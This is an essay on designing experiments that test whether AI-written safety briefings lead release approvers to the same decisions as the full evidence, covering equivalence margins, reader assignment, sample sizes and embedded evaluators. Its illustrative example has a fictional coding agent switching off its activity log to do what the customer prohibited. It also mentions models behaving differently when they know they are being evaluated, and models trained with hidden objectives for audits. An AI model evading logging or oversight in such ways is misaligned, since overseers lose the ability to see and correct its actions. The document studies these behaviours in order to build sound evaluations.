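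No formula can correct for careless readers. Sloppy work makes a difference harder to find, which counts against researchers in an ordinary trial but helps them in an equivalence trial. If both groups skim and approve out of habit, their decisions will match. The European Medicines Agency calls the ability to detect a real difference "assay sensitivity" and describes a third group on placebo as the ideal way to check it, where ethics allow. The counterpart here would be a third group of readers who get only the model's name and the question. If they decide like everyone else, the experiment provides no evidence about the briefing.

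### Choosing the margin

The margin determines what a pass means, and no statistical procedure can set it. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* (2025) suggests asking what the smallest difference is that would make people reject the new method in favour of the old. For a briefing, the approver could ask how many extra approvals per 100 decisions would make them insist on the full evidence. Researchers often don't explain how they chose the margin. *Non-Inferiority Trials*, a systematic review, found that 36.7% of non-inferiority trials published in 2014 gave an explanation, rising to 56.8% in 2019.

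Lakens proposes that researchers with no practical or theoretical basis for a margin use the smallest effect their sample can reliably detect. Lakens was writing for psychologists, who can seldom tell from theory which effects are too small to matter. The European Medicines Agency rejects this approach, arguing that if a trial of feasible size can't rule out a difference that matters, the researchers should admit it rather than pick a margin they can achieve. The agency is surely right for safety briefings, because with 20 readers in each group and approval rates near 70%, Lakens's rule would give a margin of about 42 percentage points, and almost any briefing could pass.

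It is harder to decide whether the hours a briefing saves justify a wider margin. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials* recommends that investigators weigh the new method's advantages when they set the margin. The agency does not accept assumed advantages as grounds for a wider margin and wants researchers to demonstrate them separately. Keeping the two judgements separate lets an approver who learns that a briefing saves seven hours and raises approval by up to 8 points decide whether the trade is worthwhile. The approver can't do this if someone has already widened the definition of "equivalent" to account for the seven hours.

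The margin need not be the same in both directions. A mistaken refusal usually causes a delay, and someone will probably look at the evidence again. A mistaken approval may be impossible to reverse, such as when the company publishes the model's weights. So the experimenters might let the briefing lower approval by up to 15 points but raise it by no more than 5. The result for groups of 200 in the table would then fail, because the interval extends to 9.6. But if the new model would replace one with a known security flaw, refusing it leaves the flawed model in use, so it may be better to set the tighter limit on mistaken refusals.

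A test of only the dangerous direction is called a non-inferiority test. Drug researchers use it to show that a new treatment doesn't increase the risk of side effects by an unacceptable amount. On its own it is too weak for briefings, because a briefing that said only "This model is extremely dangerous" would pass easily. The looser limit on false refusals is meant to rule out such briefings.

The experimenters also need a limit on false approvals among the packs that full-evidence readers refuse. The briefings that turned all ten refusals into approvals raised the overall approval rate by only 10 points, from 90% to 100%, so they could pass a test with a 15-point margin on the overall rate. But only ten packs can be used to check this second limit. Even if the briefing group had refused all ten, the true rate of false approvals could be as high as 26% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95%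 interval).

### How the result depends on the approver's threshold

A briefing can pass all these tests with one set of readers and fail with another who tolerate less risk. Take two packs. Read in full, the first suggests a 2% chance that releasing the model will lead to serious harm, and the second suggests 8%. The briefings are vaguer and suggest 4% for both. An approver refuses if the risk is above some threshold:

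| Threshold | Decision from the full evidence | Decision from the briefings | Average gain lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Refuse both | Refuse both | 0 |
| 3% | Approve the first, refuse the second | Refuse both | 0.67 |
| 5% | Approve the first, refuse the second | Approve both | 1.00 |
| 10% | Approve both | Approve both | 0 |

If all the readers in an experiment had a threshold of 10%, the experiment would find perfect agreement. An approver with a threshold of 5% who relied on that result would release the second model, which they would have refused if they had read the full evidence.

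The last column depends on how common each kind of pack is. If packs like the first are twice as common as packs like the second, the average risk is (2 + 2 + 8)/3 = 4%, so the briefings are vague but not biased. If the two kinds were equally common, the average would be 5%, and the briefings would also understate the risk. The gain from refusing a model is its risk minus the threshold. With the 2-to-1 mix and a threshold of 5%, a reader of the full evidence refuses one pack in three and gains 3 points on it, an average of 1 point per pack, while a reader of the briefings refuses none and so gains 0.

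In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) called one experiment more informative than another if, in every decision problem, any expected loss achievable with the second is also achievable with the first. An "experiment" here is any source of evidence about an unknown state of the world, so the term covers both an evidence pack and a briefing. An ideal reader of the full evidence can never do worse than a reader of the briefing, because they could always write the briefing themselves and decide from that. The comparison should therefore test whether readers of the briefing can do as well as readers of the full evidence.

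QuantEcon's lecture *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that if two sources produce the same distribution of beliefs, they lead to the same decisions for every reader who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, however different the sources look. In the example, the full evidence moves readers' beliefs to 2% or 8%, while the briefings leave them at 4%. When only two states are possible, such as serious harm or none, two sources can be compared fully by calculating the average gain at every threshold from 0 to 100%. The briefings give a smaller gain than the full evidence at every threshold between 2% and 8%, and the same gain at all others. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, showed that the two-state comparison can also be made in terms of two kinds of error, which for a release decision are approving a dangerous model and refusing a safe one.

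In the 1951 paper, Blackwell proved that reporting only the probabilities that the evidence supports is as good as reporting the evidence itself. In principle, then, a one-line briefing that gives the correct risk would be enough for an approver with any risk threshold. But this holds only if the number is right and the approver trusts it, and only for decisions that depend on that one risk. The theorem also doesn't cover the limits of real readers, such as fatigue. Someone who is exhausted by page 300 of the full evidence may well decide worse than someone with a good five-page briefing.

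### What to record besides the verdict

A verdict shows only whether a reader judged the risk to be above or below a threshold. Experimenters can also ask each reader for the probability of a precisely defined harm, such as a serious incident within a year of release, and for the risk above which they would refuse. They can then use the probabilities to work out what readers would have decided at any other threshold. They should still compare the probabilities separately for each evidence pack, because the overall distribution would be unchanged if readers of the full evidence estimated 2% for one pack and 8% for another, and readers of the briefings estimated the reverse.

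For small probabilities, a margin on the ratio makes more sense than one on the difference. The gap between 2% and 4% is only 2 points, but the second risk is double the first. Regulators use ratios to compare a generic drug with the original. Tomek and colleagues cite the rule that the 90% interval for the ratio of the two drugs' average measurements must fall between 0.80 and 1.25. The limits for a briefing would probably need to be wider, perhaps from one half to double, because people's estimates of rare events vary so much.

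Omoumi and Obuchowski warn that a new scan can replace the old one only if it supplies every kind of information doctors took from the old one. Similarly, an approver decides more than whether to release a model. Both groups might approve Anthropic's new model, but readers who had seen the stronger attacking tool's results on page 86 might require the company to fix the older model that sometimes answers in the new one's place before release. If 60% of full-evidence readers set that condition and 10% of briefing readers do, the groups have decided differently, even if everyone approved the release. Experimenters can give readers a list of possible conditions, with room to add others, and compare how often each group chooses each one.

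Readers should also be able to say that they need more evidence, and to name it. A briefing reader who asks for the results of stronger attacks has noticed a gap, and would do much less harm as an approver than one who approves without asking. Such requests should not be counted as refusals, because merging answer categories can change the measured agreement. In a survey described in the York notes, people twice answered a question about coughing, with "don't know" as an option. Merging "don't know" with "no" raised raw agreement from 73% to 78% but lowered kappa from 0.41 to 0.39.

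## How to run the experiment on a safety briefing

Suppose a company called Northfield wants to sell a coding agent called Tern, a language model with software that lets it edit files and run programs on a customer's computers. A Northfield executive will decide whether to release Tern after reading a five-page briefing written by an AI model. An outside team wants to know whether briefings like this one lead readers to the decision they would make from the full evidence. The team could proceed as follows, with illustrative numbers.

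1. Prepare evidence packs of about 180 pages for Tern and three other fictional coding agents. Make two versions of each pack, one in which the agent has a serious flaw and one in which it doesn't.
2. Ask the same question about every agent: "Should the company release this agent to paying customers this month?" Allow only yes or no, and ask about conditions afterwards.
3. Have Northfield's AI model write five briefings on each version of each pack, 40 in all.
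4. Recruit 160 readers and draw lots to decide who reads what.
5. Allow a full day for a pack and an hour for a briefing.
6. Collect each reader's decision, and only then their reasons and estimates of risk.
7. Analyse the decisions according to a plan published before the first reader started.

### The packs and the question

Readers can't have followed the news about a fictional agent, and its evidence contains no trade secrets. But invented evidence tends to be tidier than real evidence. The team can reduce this problem by adapting public documents. Barrett and colleagues did something similar for their fictional robotics company. They chose to study the risk of scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers' intentions, because Google DeepMind had already published a safety case they could use. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe.

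The packs should cover both the model and the software around it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, warned that people who test only the model may miss the effect of this software, which can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

A vague question makes readers disagree even when they have read the same thing, and that can hide the effect of a briefing. Hobson and colleagues learned this from an earlier study of news summaries that defined relevance more loosely. People who read the full stories agreed with one another only 75% of the time, and the researchers could draw no conclusions about the summaries. For the later experiment with 20 students, they chose a narrower task and wrote out what counted as relevant to each event. Pairs of students who read the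 full stories then agreed 84% of the time. Northfield's readers should likewise get the company's actual release policy, including the harms it covers and the level of risk it accepts. They shouldn't also get a checklist invented for the experiment, because the executive won't have one.

Hobson and colleagues allowed only two answers because they expected unsure participants to keep choosing "somewhat relevant" if it were offered. Unsure approvers might choose "release with restrictions" in the same way. Asking for a yes or no first forces a decision, and readers who say yes can then choose restrictions from a list.

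### Several briefings from each pack

A language model given the same pack twice will usually write two different briefings. If the executive is about to rely on one particular briefing, the team should test that one. But if Northfield wants to know whether its way of producing briefings is sound, the team needs to test a sample of briefings produced that way. Testing only one briefing on a hundred readers would measure its effect quite well but reveal little about the next one.

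The team should use Northfield's normal prompt and settings and keep every briefing the model writes, including the weak ones. If a manager usually edits the draft, the manager should edit these drafts too, without knowing which agents have flaws.

### Separate readers, or the same readers twice

If one group reads the briefing and another reads the full evidence, no one can remember one document while judging the other. But the groups may differ by chance. In a group of 20, two or three unusually cautious people can shift the approval rate by 10 or 15 percentage points.

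If the same people read both the briefing and the full evidence, their caution affects both decisions and largely cancels out. They have to read the briefing first, because someone who has read on page 140 of the full evidence that Tern switches off its own activity log can't forget it when judging the briefing. They may then stick to their first answer to be consistent, which would make the briefing look better than it is.

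Hobson and colleagues had the same people judge summaries and full stories, and ran a small experiment to see whether the order mattered. They tried ten orders, from a summary immediately followed by its story to a gap of a week between them, and reported detailed results for two. In one, participants judged the stories in the first week, then the summaries and the same stories again in the second. In the other, they judged both in the first week and only the stories in the second. One participant judged every story the same way both times, and the other changed a single judgment. Judgments of summaries matched those of stories only 50 to 70% of the time.

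Hobson and colleagues concluded that the order did not bias people's judgments. The evidence is weak because there were only two participants and each percentage came from about ten judgments. Participants would also have given the same answers a week later if they remembered their earlier ones. Even if the conclusion holds for short news stories, a reader is much more likely to remember a shocking test result and a decision that took a day to reach.

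With several packs, the team can avoid most of this trade-off. A Latin square is a table in which every condition appears once in each row and once in each column. Here the rows are groups of 40 readers, the columns are agents, and two further conditions join the briefing and the full evidence:

| | Tern | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Full evidence | Briefing | Briefing and evidence | Question only |
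| Group B | Briefing | Briefing and evidence | Question only | Full evidence |
| Group C | Briefing and evidence | Question only | Full evidence | Briefing |
| Group D | Question only | Full evidence | Briefing | Briefing and evidence |

No one reads both the briefing and the full evidence about the same agent, so memory of one can't affect their judgment of the other. Each reader makes one decision in each of the four conditions, so a very cautious reader lowers approval in all four. An agent that looks unusually dangerous also affects all four equally. Hobson and colleagues used the same method in their first experiment. They put the 20 students in ten pairs, and each pair judged two of the 20 events in each of the ten versions of the text. No two pairs had the same combination of versions and events.

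Experience can still carry over from one agent to the next. A reader who has spent a day with the full evidence on Tern knows what tests to expect, and may be more suspicious of a briefing on Agent 2 that doesn't mention them. Hobson and colleagues presented their material in random order to reduce such effects. Northfield's team could ask the question-only item first, before readers have learned anything, and put the other three in random order. It could then repeat the main comparison using only the first document each person read, which would avoid carry-over from other documents but leave a third as many decisions to analyze.

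### Readers with no document, and readers with both

The question-only readers get a one-line description of the agent and serve as a control, like the placebo group in a drug trial. If 80% of them would release the agent, and 85% of both the briefing readers and the full-evidence readers would, the match between those two groups is weak evidence that the briefing is a good summary, because a page of reassurance containing no evidence might have produced the same result.

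The fourth condition is closest to what an executive does in practice. These readers get the briefing and may open the pack, but they have only an hour for both. At two minutes a page, the briefing takes ten minutes and leaves time for 25 of the pack's 180 pages. The team should log which pages they open. If 70% of people approve a flawed agent after reading only the briefing, and 40% do when they can also open the pack, many readers found what the briefing left out, perhaps because it gave useful page references. If the second figure is 68%, access to the pack does little to protect the approver. Researchers who tested short investment prospectuses also used three groups rather than two.

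### Experts, or people like the approver

An expert in AI testing may notice that a briefing on a coding agent doesn't mention prompt injection tests, and refuse to approve the agent until someone supplies the results. But an executive may not know that these tests exist. Running the experiment only with experts could therefore make a briefing look safer than it would be for an executive to rely on.

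Executives have the opposite weakness, because they may miss the importance of a result on page 140 when they read the full evidence. If they do, they approve the agent from either document and the groups match. The team can't solve this by giving experts the full evidence and executives the briefing, because it couldn't tell whether a difference in decisions came from the documents or the readers.

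The best design is probably to recruit both experts and people like the approver, randomly assign readers within each group to the briefing or the full evidence, and report each group's results separately. The results for people like the approver should decide whether the briefing passes, since the claim is about approvers. The experts' decisions from the full evidence provide a second standard. If most experts refuse an agent and most executives approve it after reading the same 180 pages, Northfield has a problem that the briefing didn't cause.

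Real approvers are scarce, and a company may have only one committee of five. Managers who approve product launches in other risky industries are a reasonable substitute, as are former executives and board members. If a committee will make the decision, the team could have readers decide alone, then discuss the agent and decide again in groups of five who have all read the same kind of document. Each group produces only one final decision, so this takes many more people.

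### The session and the analysis

Hobson and colleagues timed their participants but set no limit. The Northfield team sets time limits because they are part of what it is testing. Briefing readers get an hour, the same as the executive will have. Full-evidence readers need about six hours to read 180 pages, and they get a day because their decisions are the standard for judging the others. The team could add a group that has one hour with the full pack, to see what the executive might do without a briefing. That comparison would be fair for Northfield, but the group's decisions shouldn't be used as the standard for decision equivalence because an hour is too short to read the full pack.

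Full-evidence readers must not use AI tools. Many people given 180 pages will ask a chatbot for a summary, and the experiment would then compare one AI-written summary with another. The team should provide computers without such tools and have someone in the room, as Hobson and colleagues did in their second experiment. They also stopped participants from changing earlier answers.

Readers should give their decision first, because a question about the probability of disaster could make them more cautious. Questions about risk, conditions and missing evidence can follow. Readers can also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters, as in Barrett and colleagues' method for assessing a decision-maker's understanding. A briefing reader who approves a flawed agent and leaves that list empty is more worrying than one who approves it with doubts.

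Publishing the analysis plan beforehand (preregistration) stops the team from choosing a convenient analysis after seeing the data. Suppose the team could count approvals with conditions in three defensible ways, exclude careless readers by either of two rules, and drop any one of the four agents or none. One of these 30 possible analyses may well show equivalence by luck. The plan should fix these choices and the equivalence margin.

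The team should also keep every reader in the group they were randomly assigned to. Some full-evidence readers will give up after 50 pages. If the team excludes them, the remaining full-evidence readers will be more patient than the briefing readers, and perhaps more cautious. The team can report the results without those who quit as a secondary analysis.

### Planted findings

Most agents that reach an approver are probably acceptable, and a poor briefing on an acceptable agent may lead to the same decision as a good one. The team therefore plants a finding that should change the decision. It makes two evidence packs that differ only in that finding, has the AI model write briefings on both, and measures how much the finding lowers approval.

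In the flawed version of Tern's pack, for example, Tern switches off its activity log in 6 of 1,200 test tasks, does something the customer prohibited, and switches the log back on. In the other version, it leaves the log on and obeys the customer in those six tasks. In every cell of the Latin square where readers get a document, half the readers get the flawed version.

Suppose the results, averaged over the four agents, are as follows:

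| | Approve the unflawed version | Approve the flawed version | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full evidence | 85% | 25% | 60 |
| Briefing | 85% | 70% | 15 |

The share of the finding's effect that reaches readers of the briefings is

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{drop in approval with briefings}}{\text{drop in approval with full evidence}} = \frac{85 - 70}{85 - 25} = 0.25$$

On the flawed versions, briefing readers approve almost three times as often as full-evidence readers. A team that tested only the unflawed versions would miss this difference, because the two groups agree perfectly on those.

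A share of 0.25 can arise in two ways. Every briefing might mention the log but play it down, so that readers react only mildly. Or 5 of the 20 briefings on flawed agents might report it clearly while the other 15 leave it out. If readers of the first five approve 25% of the time and readers of the other 15 approve 85% of the time, the average is again 70%. Northfield needs to change how its AI model describes bad results in the first case, and how the model selects them in the second. With only one briefing per pack, the team could easily have seen the whole effect or none of it. The team should therefore check which briefings mention the finding and report approval separately for briefings with and without it.

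The estimate is also imprecise, because each of the four percentages comes from 80 decisions. Even if all the decisions were independent, the 95% interval for the share would run from about 0.04 to 0.48. The team could say that most of the effect is probably lost, but not whether almost all of it is.

The calculation makes sense only if the finding changes the decisions of full-evidence readers. If most of them overlook it, approval might fall by 5 points with the full evidence and 4 points with the briefings. The share would be 0.8, which would look excellent even though almost nobody noticed the flaw. Before the experiment, the team should show the finding alone to a few people and ask whether they would still release the agent, and it could also decide to calculate the share only if approval falls by at least 30 points with the full evidence.

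The share can also exceed 1. If approval falls from 85% to 10% with the briefings, the share is 1.25. The briefings may have exaggerated the flaw, or they may have put it on the first page while some full-evidence readers missed it in the appendix. The experts' decisions can help the team tell which happened.

Several practical details affect whether a planted finding is a fair test:

- The team must change every table and paragraph that depends on the six tasks. Otherwise the AI model might notice a contradiction in the pack and mention the flaw only for that reason.
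- The finding should appear in different places for different agents, such as a results table for Tern and a single transcript for Agent 2. If the briefings report only the first kind, the model is probably relying on tables and headings.
- Some planted findings should be reassuring, such as a successful repair of a known flaw. A process that reports the flaw but leaves out the repair leads to false refusals.
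- The AI model should receive the packs in its usual way, with no sign of a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier work with OpenAI which showed that models behave differently when they are aware of evaluation and oversight.
- Readers should know that some of the evidence is fictional, and altered packs must never reach someone who is making a real decision.

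Real models with known flaws could supply more realistic packs. Researchers who study safety audits train models to have a hidden flaw so that they can check whether auditors find it. In 2025, for instance, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and three of the four teams challenged to identify the objective succeeded. The experimenters could run such a model and its unflawed counterpart through the same tests and compile a pack on each. The transcripts would be real, but the two models would probably differ in other small ways, whereas editing a pack changes exactly one thing. Using some packs of each kind would be sensible.

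### Who could read a company's real evidence

Anyone can read a fictional pack, but a test on a company's real evidence requires readers whom the company trusts with unpublished results. In practice, these are employees or outside assessors.

There are enough employees to form two groups, but some will have worked on the model, and many own shares that may rise if the model sells. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to own no equity in the company they evaluate, which would rule out employees who own shares. The team should at least exclude anyone who worked on the model and hide individual answers from managers.

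On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started to give a team from METR access similar to an employee's. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in a Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, that six METR staff have company equipment and office space. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks, and it cannot veto what they publish.

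OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16, with narrower terms and four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* warns that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but finds that it falls short of Altman's promise, and quotes Apollo's account of its publication terms.

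| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff on site for six weeks from early December |
| What they can see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and usually model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and flagged behaviour | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents |
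| What the company can have removed from their reports | Information in categories fixed beforehand, as Anthropic interprets them | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | None on conclusions | Information from talks with employees needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

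METR can tell the public what access it had, and the other two can tell the public how redactions affected their conclusions.

Anthropic's terms have varied between reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an earlier agreement that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it, though Anthropic did neither. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted information. An experimenter should therefore rely on the project's own contract rather than the general announcement.

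These assessors are too few to serve as the readers. Dividing six people into two groups leaves three in each. Even if all three briefing readers approved and all three full-evidence readers refused, a split that extreme in either direction would occur by chance one time in ten. After weeks inside the company, the assessors would also know too much to judge a briefing as a newcomer would. Their colleagues can't serve either, because Anthropic's agreement walls the METR team off from the rest of METR, and under the confidentiality rules that METR (2026) describes, only researchers involved in a model's evaluation may see that model's output.

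They could run the experiment instead, with employees as readers. They would check that the pack is complete, assign the readers at random and keep the answers from management. In their report they could give approval rates without revealing the evidence behind them. Under Transluce's terms, however, they couldn't publish results about a model that OpenAI was using only internally, and a model awaiting a release decision is usually in that position. The complete findings would still go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo's terms leave unclear whether an employee's answer in an experiment would count as information from a discussion with employees, so the parties should settle that before they start.

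The company may also remove sensitive results from the pack before anyone reads it, in which case the full-evidence group no longer has the full evidence. Such removals can change readers' judgments. According to 春夏冬, METR's reviewers judged two routes to sabotage riskier after they saw material missing from Anthropic's public report. Someone with complete access should therefore compare the pack with the original and state whether the missing parts could change a reader's decision.

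## How many readers it takes, what it costs, and whether AI can replace them

Northfield's experiment would produce 80 decisions from the full evidence and 80 from briefings on the unflawed agents. That is enough to test for equivalence within 20 percentage points, but a 10-point margin would require more than three times as many decisions. Nearly all the cost is the time people spend on the full evidence. Published experiments suggest that AI models can help find bad briefings before a human test, but not that they can replace people in the test to save that time.

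### How many judgments each group needs

If the true approval rate p is the same in both groups, the number of independent judgments each group needs for the two one-sided tests is

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta/2})^2\; p(1-p)}{\Delta^2}$$

The equivalence calculator in Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators*, an online tool for planning clinical trials, uses this formula. Δ is the equivalence margin, and α is the error rate allowed in each one-sided test, here 5%. β is the chance of failing to show equivalence when the groups are alike, which is 20% at 80% power. The experiment can fail in either direction, so the formula uses β/2, or 10%, for each. A table in Flight and Julious (2016), *Practical guide to sample size calculations*, lists the z-values as 1.645 for 5% and 1.282 for 10%.

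With 80% approval and a margin of 10 points,

$$n = \frac{2 \times (1.645 + 1.282)^2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{0.1^2} \approx 274.1$$

so each group needs 275 judgments. Doubling the margin to 20 points divides the number by four, to 69. The approval rate matters too. At 50% each group would need 429 judgments, and at 85% it would need 219, the same figure as in a worked example from UC Davis Health.

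The formula assumes that the briefing has no effect on approval, so it underestimates the sample needed if there is one. Suppose a briefing raises approval from 80% to 83%, well inside the 10-point margin. With 275 judgments in each group, the experiment would show equivalence only about 67% of the time. Raising that to 80% of the time would take about 380 judgments per group. For such cases, Flight and Julious calculate the chance of showing equivalence at one sample size, then increase the size until that chance is high enough.

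We can convert judgments into hours by assuming that a full reading takes 10 hours (300 pages at two minutes a page) and reading a briefing and deciding takes half an hour.

| Margin | Error rate in each test | Judgments per group | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 5% | 69 | 725 |
| 10 points | 5% | 275 | 2,900 |
| 10 points | 2.5% | 337 | 3,500 |
| 5 points up, 15 points down | 5% | 792 | 8,300 |

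The third row follows the European Medicines Agency's stricter rule, and the last uses the lopsided margin that is stricter about mistaken approvals. At $100 an hour, the 2,900 hours would cost about $290,000, not including the cost of preparing packs and recruiting readers.

About 95% of those hours go to the full-evidence group, so equal groups are wasteful. A three-to-one split, with 549 briefing readers and 183 full-evidence readers, gives the same precision as two groups of 275 and takes 2,100 hours instead of 2,900. But the team would have to recruit 732 people instead of 550, and finding the extra people may be harder than paying for the extra hours.

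### Why more readers can't make up for too few packs

The team could recruit fewer people by having each of them judge several packs. But a cautious reader tends to refuse on all of them, so five judgments from one person contain less information than five from different people. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the usual correction, called the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho\,(m - 1)$$

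Here m is the number of judgments per reader and ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same reader. If each reader judges five packs and the correlation is 0.1, the design effect is 1.4. Each group then needs 385 judgments instead of 275, and the total time rises by 40% to about 4,000 hours. But each group needs only 77 people, if the team can find people willing to spend 50 hours reading evidence packs. In education research most such correlations lie between 0 and 0.20, and at 0.20 the increase would be 80%.

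This applies when each person stays in one group. In a Latin square like Northfield's, a reader's caution partly cancels out, so the same correlation of 0.1 reduces the number of readers needed by about 10%, to 247. Each of them decides once from a briefing and once from a full pack.

The calculations so far include differences between readers but not between packs. A briefing might omit the decisive result for one agent and report it clearly for another, so testing even a thousand readers on one pack would reveal almost nothing about the others.

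Suppose the effect of the briefings on approval varies from pack to pack with a standard deviation of 15 points. With five packs, the average effect has a standard error of at least 15/√5, or 6.7 points, however many readers take part. To show equivalence within a 10-point margin, the team needs a standard error below 10/1.645, or 6.1 points, even if the observed difference is zero. Five packs are therefore too few to show that the process is equivalent on packs in general. Forty packs would be enough, with about 530 judgments in each group.

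*Statistical power and optimal design in experiments in which samples of participants respond to samples of stimuli* reports the same limit for psychology experiments in which every participant sees every stimulus. As the number of participants grows, power approaches a maximum that depends on the stimuli and may be low. A companion article, *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*, recommends that replications use new stimuli, and often more of them. Doing this for safety briefings would take a lot of work, because someone has to assemble each extra pack.

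### If experts must read everything, why not let them decide?

To validate one briefing, experts have to read the full evidence, and once they have, they could make the decision themselves or tell the approver what they think. I don't see an answer to this objection for a single release, because it isn't worth spending 2,900 hours to check whether a briefing can save one approver nine and a half hours.

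The case for the test is that it validates a process for writing briefings, so the experiment doesn't have to be repeated for each decision. The team runs the process on stored packs, and if it passes, approvers use its briefings for later decisions. If reading a briefing instead of the full pack saves each approver 9.5 hours, the 2,900 hours are recovered after about 304 readings, or 61 decisions by a committee of five.

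A company that releases four frontier models a year would take 15 years to reach that point. It would do better to have three experts read the full evidence before each release, which would take 120 hours a year. The test makes more sense for frequent decisions, such as which agents may work unsupervised inside a large company, or for a process that many companies share. Besides saving hours, the test helps the many approvers who would never have read the full evidence. It gives them some evidence about a briefing they would otherwise have trusted blindly.

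Stored packs make later tests much cheaper because testers can reuse the full-evidence decisions. If Northfield changes its prompt or replaces the AI model that writes its briefings, 275 new people can read the new briefings in about 138 hours. But the new readers may differ from the people who read the full evidence two years earlier, and if those earlier readers happened to be unusually cautious, their caution distorts every later comparison. Having a small new group read the full evidence in each round would help to reveal such a shift.

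All of this holds only while new cases resemble the stored ones. A process that passed on coding agents whose flaws appeared in results tables may fail on an agent whose flaw is visible only in a few transcripts. The packs may also grow from 300 pages to 3,000, or the company may start to test for a danger that no stored pack mentions. A past pass tells us least about the least familiar models, which may well also be the most dangerous. Companies could keep checking by having a panel read the full evidence for a random sample of new cases. But even if the panel agreed with the briefing readers on 20 out of 20 cases, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval).

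### DecSum and its virtual decision-maker

A substitute reader is a language model or trained classifier that makes the decision in place of a person. In *Decision-Focused Summarization*, Hsu and Tan (2021) built one into their summarizer, DecSum, which picks sentences that lead a trained model to the same decision as the full text. They tested it on Yelp restaurant reviews, where the task was to predict a restaurant's average rating after 50 reviews from the text of its first ten.

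1. Train the decision model. Hsu and Tan had data on 18,112 restaurants and used 64% of them to train Longformer, a language model designed for long texts, to predict the later rating from the ten reviews.
2. Measure how far a summary changes the model's prediction. If X is the full text, X̃ the selected sentences and f the decision model, the faithfulness loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_F = \log\left|f(\tilde{X}) - f(X)\right|$$

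3. Add two more penalties. One is for a summary whose sentences, taken singly, lead to a different spread of predictions from the sentences in the full text. This discourages a summary of only glowing sentences when the reviews are mixed. The other is for sentences that repeat one another.
4. Build the summary one sentence at a time, each time adding the sentence that gives the lowest total loss. The program keeps the four best partial summaries at each step, in case the best first sentence leads to a poor summary. For the human test, Hsu and Tan cut the summaries off at the sentence that passed 50 tokens (words or pieces of words).

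The decision model made nearly the same predictions from the summaries as from the full text. The mean squared difference was 0.0005, which corresponds to about 0.02 stars. With summaries from PreSumm, an ordinary summarizer that also selects sentences, it was 0.339, which corresponds to about 0.6 stars.

Hsu and Tan then tested people on an easier task. They paired restaurants from the same city that had the same average rating after ten reviews but differed by at least one star after 50. Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, used the summaries to guess which restaurant would end up with the higher rating. For each summarization method, Hsu and Tan collected three guesses on each of 200 pairs.

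| Summary | Decision model correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|
| DecSum | 85.5% | 54.7% |
| PreSumm | 66.0% | 49.7% |
| Random sentences | 58.0% | 50.7% |
| Sentences that most influenced the model's prediction | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The model was also right on 85.5% of these pairs when it read the full reviews, so DecSum's summaries didn't reduce its accuracy. People who read the same summaries did only slightly better than chance. DecSum was the only method whose readers beat chance significantly, but their 4-point lead over readers of random sentences could be luck. A team that tested only with the model would have expected a huge improvement.

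The experiment also can't show whether people made the same decisions from the summaries as they would have from the full reviews. Hsu and Tan considered including a full-text group, but pilot participants found ten reviews per restaurant overwhelming, so Hsu and Tan compared the summaries with random sentences instead. Each set of ten reviews averaged 1,621 tokens, a few pages at most. If that was too much for paid online workers, a test with a 300-page evidence pack needs very different participants.

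The decision model was also sensitive to a change in sentence order that people would probably barely notice. Its accuracy on the 200 pairs fell from 85.5% to 75.0% when Hsu and Tan arranged the same DecSum sentences in the order the program had picked them rather than the order they had in the reviews.

### COSMIC and reading for any decision

DecSum works only when the decision is known in advance. In *COSMIC*, Darrin, Formont and colleagues (2024) tried to measure whether summaries preserve decisions in general. In their example, which is very close to a safety briefing, a political adviser's briefing succeeds if the politician makes the same decisions from it as they would from the source text.

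They score a summarizer by mutual information, which measures how much a summary reduces uncertainty about the text it came from. For a text T, a summary S and any question with a fixed set of answers, let P_e be the chance that the best possible reader of the summary gives a different answer from the one the full text supports. Darrin and colleagues proved that

$$P_e \le 1 - \kappa\, e^{I(T;S)}$$

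where I(T;S) is the mutual information and κ is a constant between 0 and 1 that does not depend on the summaries. More information therefore lowers the ceiling on the error rate, whatever the question. They also proved a lower limit on the error rate, which falls or stays level as the information increases.

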